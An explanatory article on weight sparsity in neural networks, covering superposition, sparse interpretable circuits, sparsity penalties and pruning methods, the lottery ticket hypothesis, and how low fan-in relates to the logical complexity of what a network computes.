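# Weight sparsity, logical complexity and interpretability in neural networks

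## Weights, zeros and two meanings of an interpretable network

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Weight sparsity is the share of these weights that are exactly zero. In most trained networks nearly every weight is nonzero, and nobody can tell what a network has learned by looking through its millions or billions of weights. Researchers have therefore asked two questions that need separate answers: whether a network with mostly zero weights computes something simpler, and whether people find it easier to understand.

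### A network as a graph

A graph is the easiest way to picture a network. Each neuron is a node. It takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In symbols, neuron *j* outputs

$$a_j = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\, a_i\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron *i*, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from *i* to *j*, $b_j$ is the bias and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. If $w_{ji}$ is zero, its term vanishes for every possible input, and neuron *i* has no direct influence on neuron *j*. A nonzero weight is thus a connection between two nodes, and a zero weight is the absence of one. The number of nonzero connections entering a neuron is its fan-in.

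A network is dense if few of its weights are zero. In an ordinary dense network, every neuron receives a connection from every neuron in the previous layer, so fan-in can run into the thousands. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes language models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), describes models with as few as about 1 in 1000 weights nonzero. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) goes further, making each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or NOR, with a fan-in of exactly two. These networks have no weights, so their sparsity is entirely in the wiring.

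The percentage of zero weights in a network does not measure how much is left to understand. A network with a billion weights, 99% of them zero, still has ten million connections. The percentage also rises if the designer adds neurons while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, as Gao and colleagues do deliberately.

### Other kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" can also describe a network's activations, meaning that only a few neurons have a nonzero output on any one input. Activation sparsity can occur in a network with no zero weights. Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of sparsity by restricting the weights of their models and allowing only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. They also found that raising weight sparsity tended to concentrate activity in fewer places.

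Mixture-of-experts models are another source of confusion because they send each input through only a few of their many subnetworks, or "experts". Most of the weights are unused on any given input, but almost all of them are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class such models as "weight-dense". Anyone drawing the network's graph can permanently leave out a zero weight but has to keep an idle neuron or expert, since the next input may activate it.

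### Superposition, and why fewer connections might help

Interest in sparse weights owes much to a theory about why dense networks are hard to interpret. Ideally, each neuron would be monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one recognisable property of the input, or feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

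The simplest demonstration in "Toy Models of Superposition" trained a network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. The result depended on how often the features were present. When they were usually present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, pointing outwards like the corners of a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so each active feature also looks like a faint trace of others. This interference reduces accuracy, but only slightly when features rarely occur together. Spaces with many dimensions also have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially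 with the number of dimensions.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that if a layer of *n* neurons responds to many more than *n* features, the average neuron must respond to more than one, so some neurons must be polysemantic. In a real language model, for example, the paper found several neurons that respond to the phrase "social security", each of which also responds to unrelated word pairs. No neuron is reserved for the phrase. The neurons' combined signal is stronger for "social security" than for the interfering alternatives, but an observer who looked at any one of them would be misled.

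There are two reasons to hope that sparse weights will make networks easier to interpret. First, Elhage and colleagues suggested that the dense networks found in practice are noisy simulations of much larger, highly sparse ones. If so, one could try to train the large sparse network directly. Second, spreading one concept over ten neurons takes at least ten incoming connections, and a later neuron that combines all ten signals needs ten more. Keeping the concept in one neuron uses fewer connections, which matters when they are scarce. Gao and colleagues give a version of this reasoning for their own method.

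Neither argument is a proof. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. They also cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Sparse weights could therefore remove the pressure towards superposition and still leave some neurons polysemantic.

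### A circuit with nine connections

In interpretability research, a circuit is the subset of a network's neurons and connections said to carry out one behaviour. A small example comes from a sparse language model that Gao and colleagues trained on Python code. Python accepts text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The model has to predict which closing mark comes next.

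The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps. First, two neurons in the earliest layer process the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it acts as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type. Then, in a later layer, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies the type to the current position. The sign of the copied number determines which closing mark the model predicts.

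Researchers usually test whether a model really works this way by ablation, which means replacing a part's value and watching what changes. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a large body of text. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation on neurons and other nodes. When they froze everything outside the circuit at its average, the model still performed the task, so the circuit is sufficient. When they removed the circuit and left the rest intact, performance collapsed, so the circuit is also necessary.

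These results are evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which a circuit or explanation matches what the full network does, but they do not fully establish it. Under a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, the behaviour must persist when a part that the explanation treats as irrelevant is replaced by any value it takes on real data, not only by its average. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. The evidence for other circuits is often weaker. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

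A circuit also describes only one behaviour, not everything its parts do. The two neurons and two attention channels in the quotation example have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter on text unrelated to closing a string.

### What a network computes, and how

The quotation example has two different kinds of explanation. One is a short statement of what function the model computes, "the model repeats the mark that opened the string". The other traces how the model computes it, through the detector, the type signal and the attention head. People call a network interpretable when they have either kind of explanation.

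A network can be interpretable in one sense but not the other. A dense model may close strings just as reliably, so the same short sentence would describe what it does, but its connections would be too tangled for anyone to trace the computation. Conversely, a network might implement a large table of arbitrary answers through clean, separate connections. A reader could then follow every step on any input but would never find a description shorter than the table.

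Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between behavioural interpretability, which treats the model as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, and mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal computation. Behavioural tests cover a finite set of inputs, and they can show that a model has some ability but not that it lacks one. This limitation is a large part of the case for the mechanistic approach, which is more laborious. A short statement of the function that is supported only by tests may fail on an untested input.

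Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, use "interpretable" more narrowly, to describe a single weight. They set the weight to zero, find the passages where the model's predictions change, and check whether a short description of those passages still holds on new text. This explains when a weight matters, but not what it contributes. A zero weight is trivially interpretable by this test, because removing it changes nothing. They sensibly leave zeros out of their success rates, since a model could otherwise score 99% just by being 99% sparse.

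### From sparse to simple, and from simple to readable

The claim that sparse networks are easier to understand usually combines two assumptions, either of which can be false while the other is true. The first is that a network with fewer nonzero weights computes something with lower logical complexity. Testing this requires mathematics and measurements on networks. The second is that people understand simpler computations better, and testing that requires studies of human readers.

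*(Sometimes) Less is More* (2025), a paper on networks that convert into logical rules, claims that a sparser network "naturally leads to simpler rules". However, *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) warns that even small weights can "smuggle" in information through high-precision values, and that sparsity does not guarantee good performance on new data. Two neurons with the same number of weights can also differ greatly in how much information they pass on. Suppose each has a fan-in of four, with every input either 0 or 1. If all four weights equal 1, the weighted sum can take only five values, and it records just how many inputs are on. If the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 8, the sum can take sixteen values, one for each combination of inputs, so later neurons can recover the entire input from it.

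The assumption that simpler circuits are easier to understand also needs testing. Gao and colleagues use circuit size as their main numerical measure of interpretability, but call it "only a proxy". To check it, they worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, spending about a researcher-day on each. A reader's feeling of having understood an explanation is not enough either. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show that an explanation is understandable but pay less attention to whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations over correct ones.

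### No agreed measure of logical complexity

Logical complexity here means the size of the smallest logical formula or circuit that represents what a network computes. The circuit is a diagram of logic gates, not a part of a trained network. The definition must also specify the kind of formula or circuit, and researchers have made different choices. Most work with Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false.

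Gherardi and Rotondo (2016), in *Measuring logic complexity can guide pattern discovery in empirical systems*, measure a function's complexity by its shortest formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs, such as (A and B) or (not C). They count the terms in that formula and divide by the number of possible input combinations. Finding the shortest formula is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case, and their analysis stops at nine inputs. *A measure for the complexity of Boolean functions* describes circuit complexity as the number of nodes in the smallest circuit that computes the function, where the nodes may be AND and OR gates or artificial neurons. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) writes the function's outputs for all inputs as a string of zeros and ones and measures how far the string compresses. *Logic Explained Networks*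 (2021) defines simplicity as each output depending on few input concepts.

*Adaptive n-ary Activation Functions for Probabilistic Boolean Logic* (Duersch, Catanach and Das, 2022) comes closest to equating sparsity with logical complexity. Its neurons have an adjustable truth table, where a function of *m* inputs needs at most $2^m$ nonzero parameters, so pushing parameters to zero favours functions of fewer inputs. But the resulting ranking of functions differs from the DNF ranking. The table compares the two rankings for AND, OR, exclusive or (XOR, true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and parity, which extends XOR to ten inputs and is true when an odd number of them are true.

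| Function | Answers for all inputs, as a string | Terms in the shortest DNF | Nonzero parameters in the truth-table neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0001 | 1 | 4 |
| OR | 0111 | 2 | 4 |
| XOR | 0110 | 2 | 1 |
| Parity of ten inputs | 1,024 digits | 512 | 1 |

Parity has the highest possible complexity by the DNF measure but is among the simplest functions by the other measure. The choice of measure also affects how complex an ordinary neuron looks. A neuron that compares the sum of its inputs with a threshold is a single node in a circuit built from neurons, but Gherardi and Rotondo found that threshold functions of this general kind are more complex than typical random functions when written in DNF.

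## How training drives weights to zero

Finding the shortest formula for what a network computes would take far too long to repeat at every step of training. A cost on the weights is easy to calculate, so researchers penalise those instead. Training normally lowers one number, the error on a set of examples. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly (the slope), then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. A penalty adds a second term to the quantity that training lowers:

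$$\text{total cost} = \text{error} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}.$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a given reduction in the penalty. The L0 penalty counts the nonzero weights, L1 adds up their absolute values, and L2 adds up their squares.

### One weight under three penalties

Suppose the error depends on a single weight $w$ as $(w-a)^2/2$. Without a penalty, training would give $w=a$. With a penalty strength of 0.5, we can compare a weight that matters little ($a=0.3$) with one that matters more ($a=1.2$).

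The L1 penalty adds $0.5|w|$ to the loss. While $w$ is positive, the slope of the total is $w-a+0.5$, which is zero at $w=a-0.5$. If $a=1.2$, the minimum is at $w=0.7$. For $a=0.3$ the formula would give −0.2, but the penalty's slope changes to −0.5 below zero, so the total is lowest at exactly $w=0$.

L2 adds a penalty of $0.25w^2$, since by convention the strength multiplies half the squared weight. The slope of the total loss is $w-a+0.5w$, which is zero at $w=a/1.5$, so the two weights end at 0.2 and 0.8.

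The L0 penalty is 0.5 for any nonzero weight, whatever its size. The total loss is therefore lowest at either $w=a$, where it is 0.5, or $w=0$, where it is $a^2/2$. If $a=0.3$, the loss at zero is only 0.045, so the weight goes to zero. If $a=1.2$, the loss at zero is 0.72, so the weight stays at 1.2.

| Penalty | Best weight when a = 0.3 | Best weight when a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 1.2 |
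| L2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| L1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| L0 | 0 | 1.2 |

L2 produces no exact zeros here because its pull, $0.5w$, weakens as the weight shrinks. L1's pull is 0.5 at every size, which is enough to bring any weight with $a$ between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero. It also reduces the useful weight from 1.2 to 0.7. A common fix, relaxed L1, uses the penalty only to select which weights to keep, then removes it and trains those weights further. In the example, this would return the 0.7 to 1.2.

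In the L1 row, the total cost is lowest at exactly zero, but ordinary gradient descent does not settle there because the slope of $|w|$ jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. With $a=0.3$ and steps of 0.1 times the slope, a weight at 0.010 moves to −0.011, then to 0.070, 0.043, 0.019, −0.003 and 0.077, and keeps crossing zero. One can delete all the tiny weights after training, but *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) found that plain L1 still gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than a method without this jump in slope.

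*spred* (Ziyin and Wang, 2022) applied that method to neural networks in general. It writes each weight as a product of two trainable numbers, $w=uv$, and puts an L2 penalty on $u$ and $v$. Among pairs with the same product, those with $|u|=|v|$ have the smallest penalty, and for them $(u^2+v^2)/2$ equals $|w|$. Minimizing with the smooth L2 penalty on the factors is therefore equivalent to minimizing with an L1 penalty on the weight. Kolb and colleagues extended the method to $D$ factors, which gives a penalty of $|w|^{2/D}$, closer to L0 as $D$ grows. The method needs a large enough step size. In one small image classifier, small steps gave a network that was not sparse but did as well on new data as one with 99.4% zeros, so one could not tell from accuracy alone whether training had produced a sparse network.

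### Making L0 trainable

L0 gives the most attractive result in the table because it removes the unimportant weight and leaves the other unchanged. But gradient descent cannot use it directly. The penalty is the same for all nonzero weights, so its slope there is zero and it doesn't push them in either direction. At zero the penalty jumps, so it has no slope. The alternative is to compare every pattern of zero and nonzero weights, but *n* weights have $2^n$ patterns, which is about $10^{90}$ for 300 weights.

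Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, got round this with random gates. They multiplied each weight by a gate $z$, a number between 0 and 1 that the computer draws afresh during training, and replaced the count of nonzero weights with its expected value:

$$\lambda\sum_i P(z_i\neq 0).$$

A probability changes smoothly, so it has a slope that training can use, but the gate must still be able to equal exactly zero. The method therefore draws a number from a smooth distribution between 0 and 1, stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. In the paper's example setting, this makes the gate exactly 0 about 23% of the time and exactly 1 equally often. Training then shifts each gate's distribution towards 0 or 1.

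The gates have been unreliable on larger networks. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) reports over 4,000 experiments on a translation model and on ResNet-50, an image classifier. The gates worked well on the translation model at low and moderate sparsity. On ResNet-50, hundreds of attempts produced either a network with full accuracy but no zero weights, or a sparse one that did little better than random guessing. This may be partly because a fixed value replaces each random gate after training, so a weight that was zero in 10% of the training draws ends up nonzero.

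A second workaround replaces the count with a smooth curve, $\sum_i (1-e^{-\beta|w_i|})$. Each term is 0 when its weight is zero and approaches 1 as the weight moves away from zero, faster for larger $\beta$. In the running example with $\beta=5$, the best values are 0 and about 1.19, almost the same as under L0. However, training can settle on a worse value. When $a=1.2$, a weight that starts between 0 and about 0.18 shrinks to zero, although 1.19 would give a much lower sum of error and penalty, because near zero the penalty pushes the weight down more strongly than the error pushes it up. L1 avoids this problem in this example because its sum of error and penalty has only one local minimum.

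Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, a paper they revised in 2026, compared this curve and relaxed L1 with a new minimax method. They treat L0 as a rough stand-in for the number of bits needed to write a network down. Their method also gives each weight a gate, open with probability $\gamma_i$, but needs no random draws:

$$\min_{\theta,w,\gamma}\;\max_{u}\;\; \text{error}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_i\gamma_i+\sum_i u_i\Big[(\theta_i-w_i\gamma_i)^2+w_i^2\gamma_i(1-\gamma_i)\Big].$$

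The network uses the weights $\theta$. The square bracket is the average squared mismatch between $\theta_i$ and a second copy, $w_i$, after gating. This average has an exact formula, so no sampling is necessary. Training alternates between adjusting $\theta$, $w$ and $\gamma$ to lower the total and raising $u$, so the penalty on any lasting mismatch keeps growing. The last term in the bracket matters most. For a weight in use, it vanishes only when the gate is certain to be open. Without it, training could make $\gamma_i$ tiny and $w_i$ huge, and incur almost no penalty for a connection that the network still relied on.

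The simpler methods outperformed the elegant minimax method. On VGG-16, an image classifier, the smooth curve left one weight in 82 nonzero and raised accuracy by 0.89 percentage points. Relaxed L1 left one in 71 and raised accuracy by 0.73 points. The minimax method left one in 34 and lowered accuracy by 3.88 points. Barth and von Petersenn suspect that lowering and raising the same quantity at once is too hard to do reliably. Two alternative procedures did not help.

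Their smooth methods still need a final pruning step, because gradient descent leaves tiny weights instead of zeros. They set weights with magnitudes below a threshold to zero, using the largest threshold that keeps accuracy within a chosen tolerance. They also remove connections that have no effect, such as those into a neuron with no remaining outputs. Using the number of connections to measure complexity requires this step too, because connections with no effect would inflate the count.

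### Deleting weights and repairing the damage

Pruning ranks the weights and deletes the lowest, without using the penalty's slope. Han, Tran and colleagues popularized the practice in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015). They trained a network, deleted every weight below a threshold, retrained the remaining weights, and repeated. This cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy, and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million. Without retraining, they could remove only about half of AlexNet's connections before accuracy fell. They also found that L1 gave better accuracy than L2 immediately after deletion, but worse accuracy after retraining.

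Later versions delete weights gradually during training. A widely used schedule raises sparsity along a cubic curve, quickly at first and slowly at the end. If the target is 90%, the network reaches 52% a quarter of the way through and 79% at the halfway point. Gale and colleagues found that this simple method matched or beat random gates at high sparsity. Gao and colleagues use a related method for their weight-sparse transformers, keeping only the largest weights throughout training.

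Size is a crude guide to importance, however. Optimal Brain Damage, a method from 1989, instead estimates how much the error would rise. In a trained network the slope is close to zero, so what counts is the curvature $H_{ii}$, which measures how sharply the error bends as weight *i* changes. Deleting the weight then costs about

$$\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2.$$

Deleting a weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 increases the loss by 0.5, while deleting a weight of 1 with curvature 0.2 increases it by only 0.1. Magnitude pruning would still delete the first weight because it is smaller.

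As *Thanos* (2025) explains, Optimal Brain Damage ignores interactions between weights. Its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon, includes them and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for deletions. Suppose two inputs always carry the same number and each has a weight of 0.5. Deleting either weight appears to increase the network's error, but the error stays the same if the other weight rises to 1.

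The full calculation needs a curvature for every pair of weights, which is impossible for a model with billions of weights. *The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (2022) approximated the curvatures from gradients. SparseGPT, a 2023 method for large language models, works through each layer's weight matrix from left to right so that all the rows can share one set of curvatures. *ROSE* (2026) improves on SparseGPT by changing that order.

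Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, returned to the 1989 formula. They took the curvatures from squared gradients that the training software already stores, and combined the scores with the cubic schedule. The schedule made a real difference. At 90% sparsity, deleting all the weights in one step and then retraining gave a language model a perplexity of 14.11, against 11.60 for gradual deletion. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text: lower is better, and 1 would be perfect.)

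### The lottery ticket hypothesis

A pruned network can perform well, but researchers who tried to train the small network from the start usually got worse results. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that the starting values caused this. They hypothesised that a randomly initialised dense network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, in no more steps.

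They initialised a network at random, trained it, deleted the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their original random values. They repeated the last three steps, deleting about 20% of the remaining weights each time. On small image classifiers, they found winning tickets with 10–20% of the original weights or fewer. As a control, they kept a ticket's connections but drew new random values for its weights. In their digit classifier, winning tickets kept the original accuracy until only 2.9% of the weights remained, whereas the redrawn networks fell below it when 21.1% remained, so the pattern of connections was not enough by itself.

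Gale and colleagues could not reproduce the result on ResNet-50 or the translation model. A later refinement, which works better in larger networks, resets the weights to their values from early in training instead of the start. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the failed control. Neurons in a layer can swap places without changing the function, so a newly initialized network may learn the same features in different positions, where the old pattern of connections doesn't fit. Rearranging the pattern to match the new positions improved accuracy significantly.

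A weight's sign also matters more than its size. In *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025), sparse networks trained better than fully random ones when they started with learned signs and random sizes, but scarcely better when they started with learned sizes and random signs. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) shows that a sparsity pattern and its signs can carry over to any random initialisation, but describes finding a winning ticket as an open problem.

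*On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks* (Paganini and Forde, 2020) is the most important follow-up for interpretability. It applied several pruning methods to the same small digit classifier and obtained subnetworks that had similar accuracy but shared few or no connections and made different mistakes. A diagram of the surviving connections can therefore show how one sparse network works, but pruning the same dense network another way can produce a different sparse network that does the task about as well.

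### The same function at a different price

Penalties on the size of weights have a further defect, because many networks can compute the same function with weights of different sizes. These networks use the ReLU function, which passes on a neuron's total if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights entering such a neuron, and its bias, by a positive number $c$ also multiplies its output by $c$. Dividing the outgoing weights by $c$ exactly cancels this change. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that this holds for each hidden neuron separately, so a network with a thousand hidden neurons has a thousand scales that one can set freely.

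A neuron with incoming weights 3 and 1, an outgoing weight of 1 and no bias has an L1 penalty of 5. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c>0$ and dividing the outgoing weight by $c$ changes the penalty to $4c+1/c$, but the network still computes the same function. The penalty is 4 when $c=0.5$ and 40.1 when $c=10$, while the L0 penalty stays at 3. A low L1 total is therefore poor evidence that a network computes something simple, unless the scales have been normalized first.

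Training with an L2 penalty tends to rescale a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to reduce the penalty. For a neuron with one incoming weight $u$ and one outgoing weight $v$, the smallest possible penalty for a given product $uv$ is proportional to $|uv|$, by the same algebra as in the factoring trick. L2 then acts like an L1 penalty on the product, so it can drive the whole neuron to zero, even though it only shrank the isolated weight in the table.

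Magnitude pruning has the same problem, since rescaling can change a weight's rank without changing its role. Rescaling doesn't affect the second-order score $\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2$, because when a weight grows by a factor of $c$, its curvature falls by a factor of $c^2$. Jang and colleagues saw a practical version of this problem in a small transformer whose components had weights on very different scales. Ranking all the weights by size led to the removal of nearly all the weights in some parts of the attention layers, while second-order scores spread the deletions more evenly.

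Another remedy is to measure paths instead of individual weights. *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) describes a penalty that multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and combines the products. Every path through the example neuron includes one factor of $c$ and one of $1/c$, which cancel, so the total is 4 at any scale.

### What sparsity costs

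Training can remove most of an image classifier's weights with little or no loss of accuracy. Barth and von Petersenn kept one in eight of ResNet-50's weights, and its accuracy was 1.2 points higher than their unpenalised network's. With relaxed L1, accuracy fell by 1.1 points at slightly lower compression.

Language models also tolerate mild pruning. *AutoAssumption* (2026) compares pruning methods on LLaMA-7B. The best method raised perplexity from 5.68 to 5.72 at 20% sparsity and 6.08 at 40%, while deleting the smallest weights raised it to 6.02 and 8.59. Interpretability research needs much higher sparsity, where the choice of training method matters greatly. The table gives perplexities for LLaMA-2-7B, which scores 5.47 when dense. One method in the table, from *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), saves memory by retraining only a small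 share of the weights at a time.

| Method | Retraining text (tokens) | 70% zeros | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | none | 26.02 | 1,514 | 5,619 | failed |
| SparseGPT, then retraining | 524 million | 7.74 | 13.41 | 18.75 | 35.53 |
| Randrianantenaina and colleagues | 67 million | 10.99 | 20.98 | 28.56 | 46.13 |
| Jang and colleagues, short run | 67 million | 12.58 | 18.84 | 24.34 | 41.05 |
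| Jang and colleagues, long run | 524 million | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

At 90% sparsity, the long run improved perplexity by more than 7 points over the short run, though it also used different text. With the long run's amount of training, replacing SparseGPT with the better method improved perplexity by less than 2 points. Even deleting the smallest weights, which ruins the model at 70% sparsity without retraining, gives a perplexity of 7.72 with retraining. Older claims that language models break down beyond 50–70% sparsity therefore mostly reflect pruning with little or no retraining.

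A fairer comparison might be with a dense model that has equally few weights. Jang and colleagues pruned a model with 1.3 billion weights to roughly the size of a dense model with 125 million, and the sparse model did slightly better (25.23 against 27.60, where lower is better). In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) pruned models to between 20% and 80% sparsity during their original training. Each sparse model's final loss matched that of a dense model whose size equalled the sparse model's average size over training. The best schedules began deleting weights after a quarter of the computation and stopped after three quarters.

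Perplexity understates the damage to harder skills. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The dense model solved 87.64% of them, but the model solved only 28.05% at 70% sparsity and 2.35% at 90%. At 70% sparsity, perplexity had risen only from 6.93 to 9.00. In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for 5 hours of overtime. The 70% sparse model correctly calculated the overtime rate of $12 but added it once instead of five times. Researchers who sparsify an existing model to study a skill need to check first that the model still has that skill.

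## When few connections give a short logical formula

If a network still performs its task after training has removed most of its weights, it may now compute something logically simpler. The argument for this starts from fan-in, the number of inputs each neuron has. If a neuron has *k* inputs, and its inputs and output are all either 0 or 1, a truth table with $2^k$ rows describes everything it does, whatever its weights are.

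### From fan-in to a formula

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, explains how to turn such a table into DNF. Each row where the output is 1 becomes an AND of all the inputs, with those that are 0 negated, and these terms are joined with ORs. The resulting formula usually has redundant terms. Two rows that differ only in the last input need at most one term between them, because the output across the pair is always 0, always 1, equal to the last input or its opposite. So $2^{k-1}$ terms are always enough, each with at most *k* literals (a literal is an input or its negation). That is 8 terms for a fan-in of 4, 512 for a fan-in of 10 and more than 500,000 for a fan-in of 20. For a dense neuron with thousands of inputs, the limit is too high to be informative.

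Replacing each neuron with its formula and keeping the connections turns the network into a logic circuit. A network of 100 neurons with a fan-in of 4 needs at most 100 × 8 × 4 = 3,200 literals. The total stays this small because the circuit computes each neuron's result once and later neurons reuse it. A single formula for the final output has to contain the earlier formulas, so its length can multiply at every layer. The function the network computes can also be complicated even when low fan-in keeps each neuron's formula short. After three layers with a fan-in of 4, the output can depend on 64 inputs, and its truth table would have $2^{64}$ rows.

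The argument also depends on neurons exchanging only zeros and ones. In most networks they exchange numbers that can take many values, and one number can carry several bits, as in the earlier example of a neuron with weights 1, 2, 4 and 8. If a neuron has two inputs that can each take sixteen values, its table has 256 rows instead of the 4 needed for binary inputs.

A neuron with a large fan-in can still have a short formula if its output is the same on all but a few rows of its truth table. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) prove in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that if a function of *n* inputs outputs 1 on *t* rows, its shortest formula has fewer than $2n \times \min(t,\, 2^n-t)$ connectives (ANDs and ORs). A neuron with 20 inputs that outputs 1 on a single row therefore needs fewer than 40 connectives, although the limit from fan-in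 alone is 524,288 terms.

### Ten weights, two thresholds

If a neuron gives each of ten inputs a weight of 1 and outputs 1 when the total reaches 10, it computes an AND, which is one term in DNF. Lowering the threshold to 5 makes it compute "at least 5 of 10", which takes 252 terms, one for each way of choosing five inputs from ten. Each set of five needs its own term because, when only those five inputs are on, the term that makes the formula true must mention all of them. A term that left one out would still be true with only the other four on, when the neuron outputs 0.

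| Threshold | Terms in the shortest DNF | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (AND) | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 |
| 7 | 120 | 840 |
| 5 | 252 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 45 | 90 |
| 1 (OR) | 10 | 10 |

Every row has the same ten weights, and therefore the same L0, L1 and L2 penalties. Only the bias differs, and a penalty on the weights does not include it.

The gap shrinks if we measure complexity by the number of two-input gates in a circuit. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) describes how to build such a circuit for any threshold neuron with whole-number weights. An adder sums the weighted inputs in binary, and a comparator checks the sum against the threshold. For "at least 5 of 10", a standard adder takes 34 gates and the comparator takes 3, or 37 in total, compared with 9 for the AND of ten inputs.

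If the weights are small, the number of gates in this construction grows roughly in proportion to fan-in, ignoring logarithmic factors. Summing over all neurons gives an upper bound for the whole network roughly proportional to its number of nonzero weights. Removing weights therefore lowers the maximum possible complexity for circuits of two-input gates. In DNF, however, a neuron with ten weights can need either 1 term or 252.

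### The many sizes of parity

The parity of ten inputs, which was very complex or very simple depending on the measure in the earlier comparison, has a long DNF because flipping any single input reverses the answer. A DNF term that left out an input would stay true when that input flipped, so every term must mention all ten inputs and therefore covers only one row of the truth table. Parity is true in half of the 1,024 rows, so the DNF has 512 terms and 5,120 literals.

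Nine two-input XORs compute the same parity function. As Mingard, Skalse and colleagues note, one threshold neuron cannot compute an XOR. Its threshold would have to be above 0, because the neuron must be off when both inputs are off. Each input's weight would have to reach the threshold alone, so the two weights together would exceed it, and the neuron would be on when both inputs are on, when it should be off. Three neurons are enough. One computes "at least one", another computes "not both", and the last computes the AND of those two. Each neuron has two weights, so an XOR takes six weights and parity takes 54.

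| Way of writing the parity of ten inputs | Size |
|---|---|
| DNF | 5,120 literals |
| Nested formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs | 112 literals |
| Threshold network with one hidden neuron per DNF term | 5,632 weights |
| Threshold network with ten hidden neurons that count | 110 weights |
| Threshold network of nine XORs | 54 weights |

The nested formula writes the XOR of A and B as (A and not B) or (not A and B). A and B each appear twice, so the length grows quickly even when the XORs form a balanced tree. The network of XORs is shorter because it computes each intermediate result once. In the counting network, each hidden neuron receives all ten inputs. One neuron checks whether at least one input is on, another whether at least two are, and so on up to ten. The output neuron adds their results with alternating signs, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one.

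A penalty on the number of weights would favour the network of XORs, in which each neuron has at most two inputs, even though no function of ten inputs has a longer DNF than the function this network computes.

### From a formula to a network and back

A sparse network can always compute a short DNF. *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that a two-layer network can represent a union of intersections, which is the set version of DNF. Each term becomes a hidden neuron with a weight of 1 for every plain literal and −1 for every negated one. The neuron's threshold is the number of plain literals, so it is on only when the whole term is true. The output neuron computes an OR by giving every hidden neuron a weight of 1 and using a threshold of 1.

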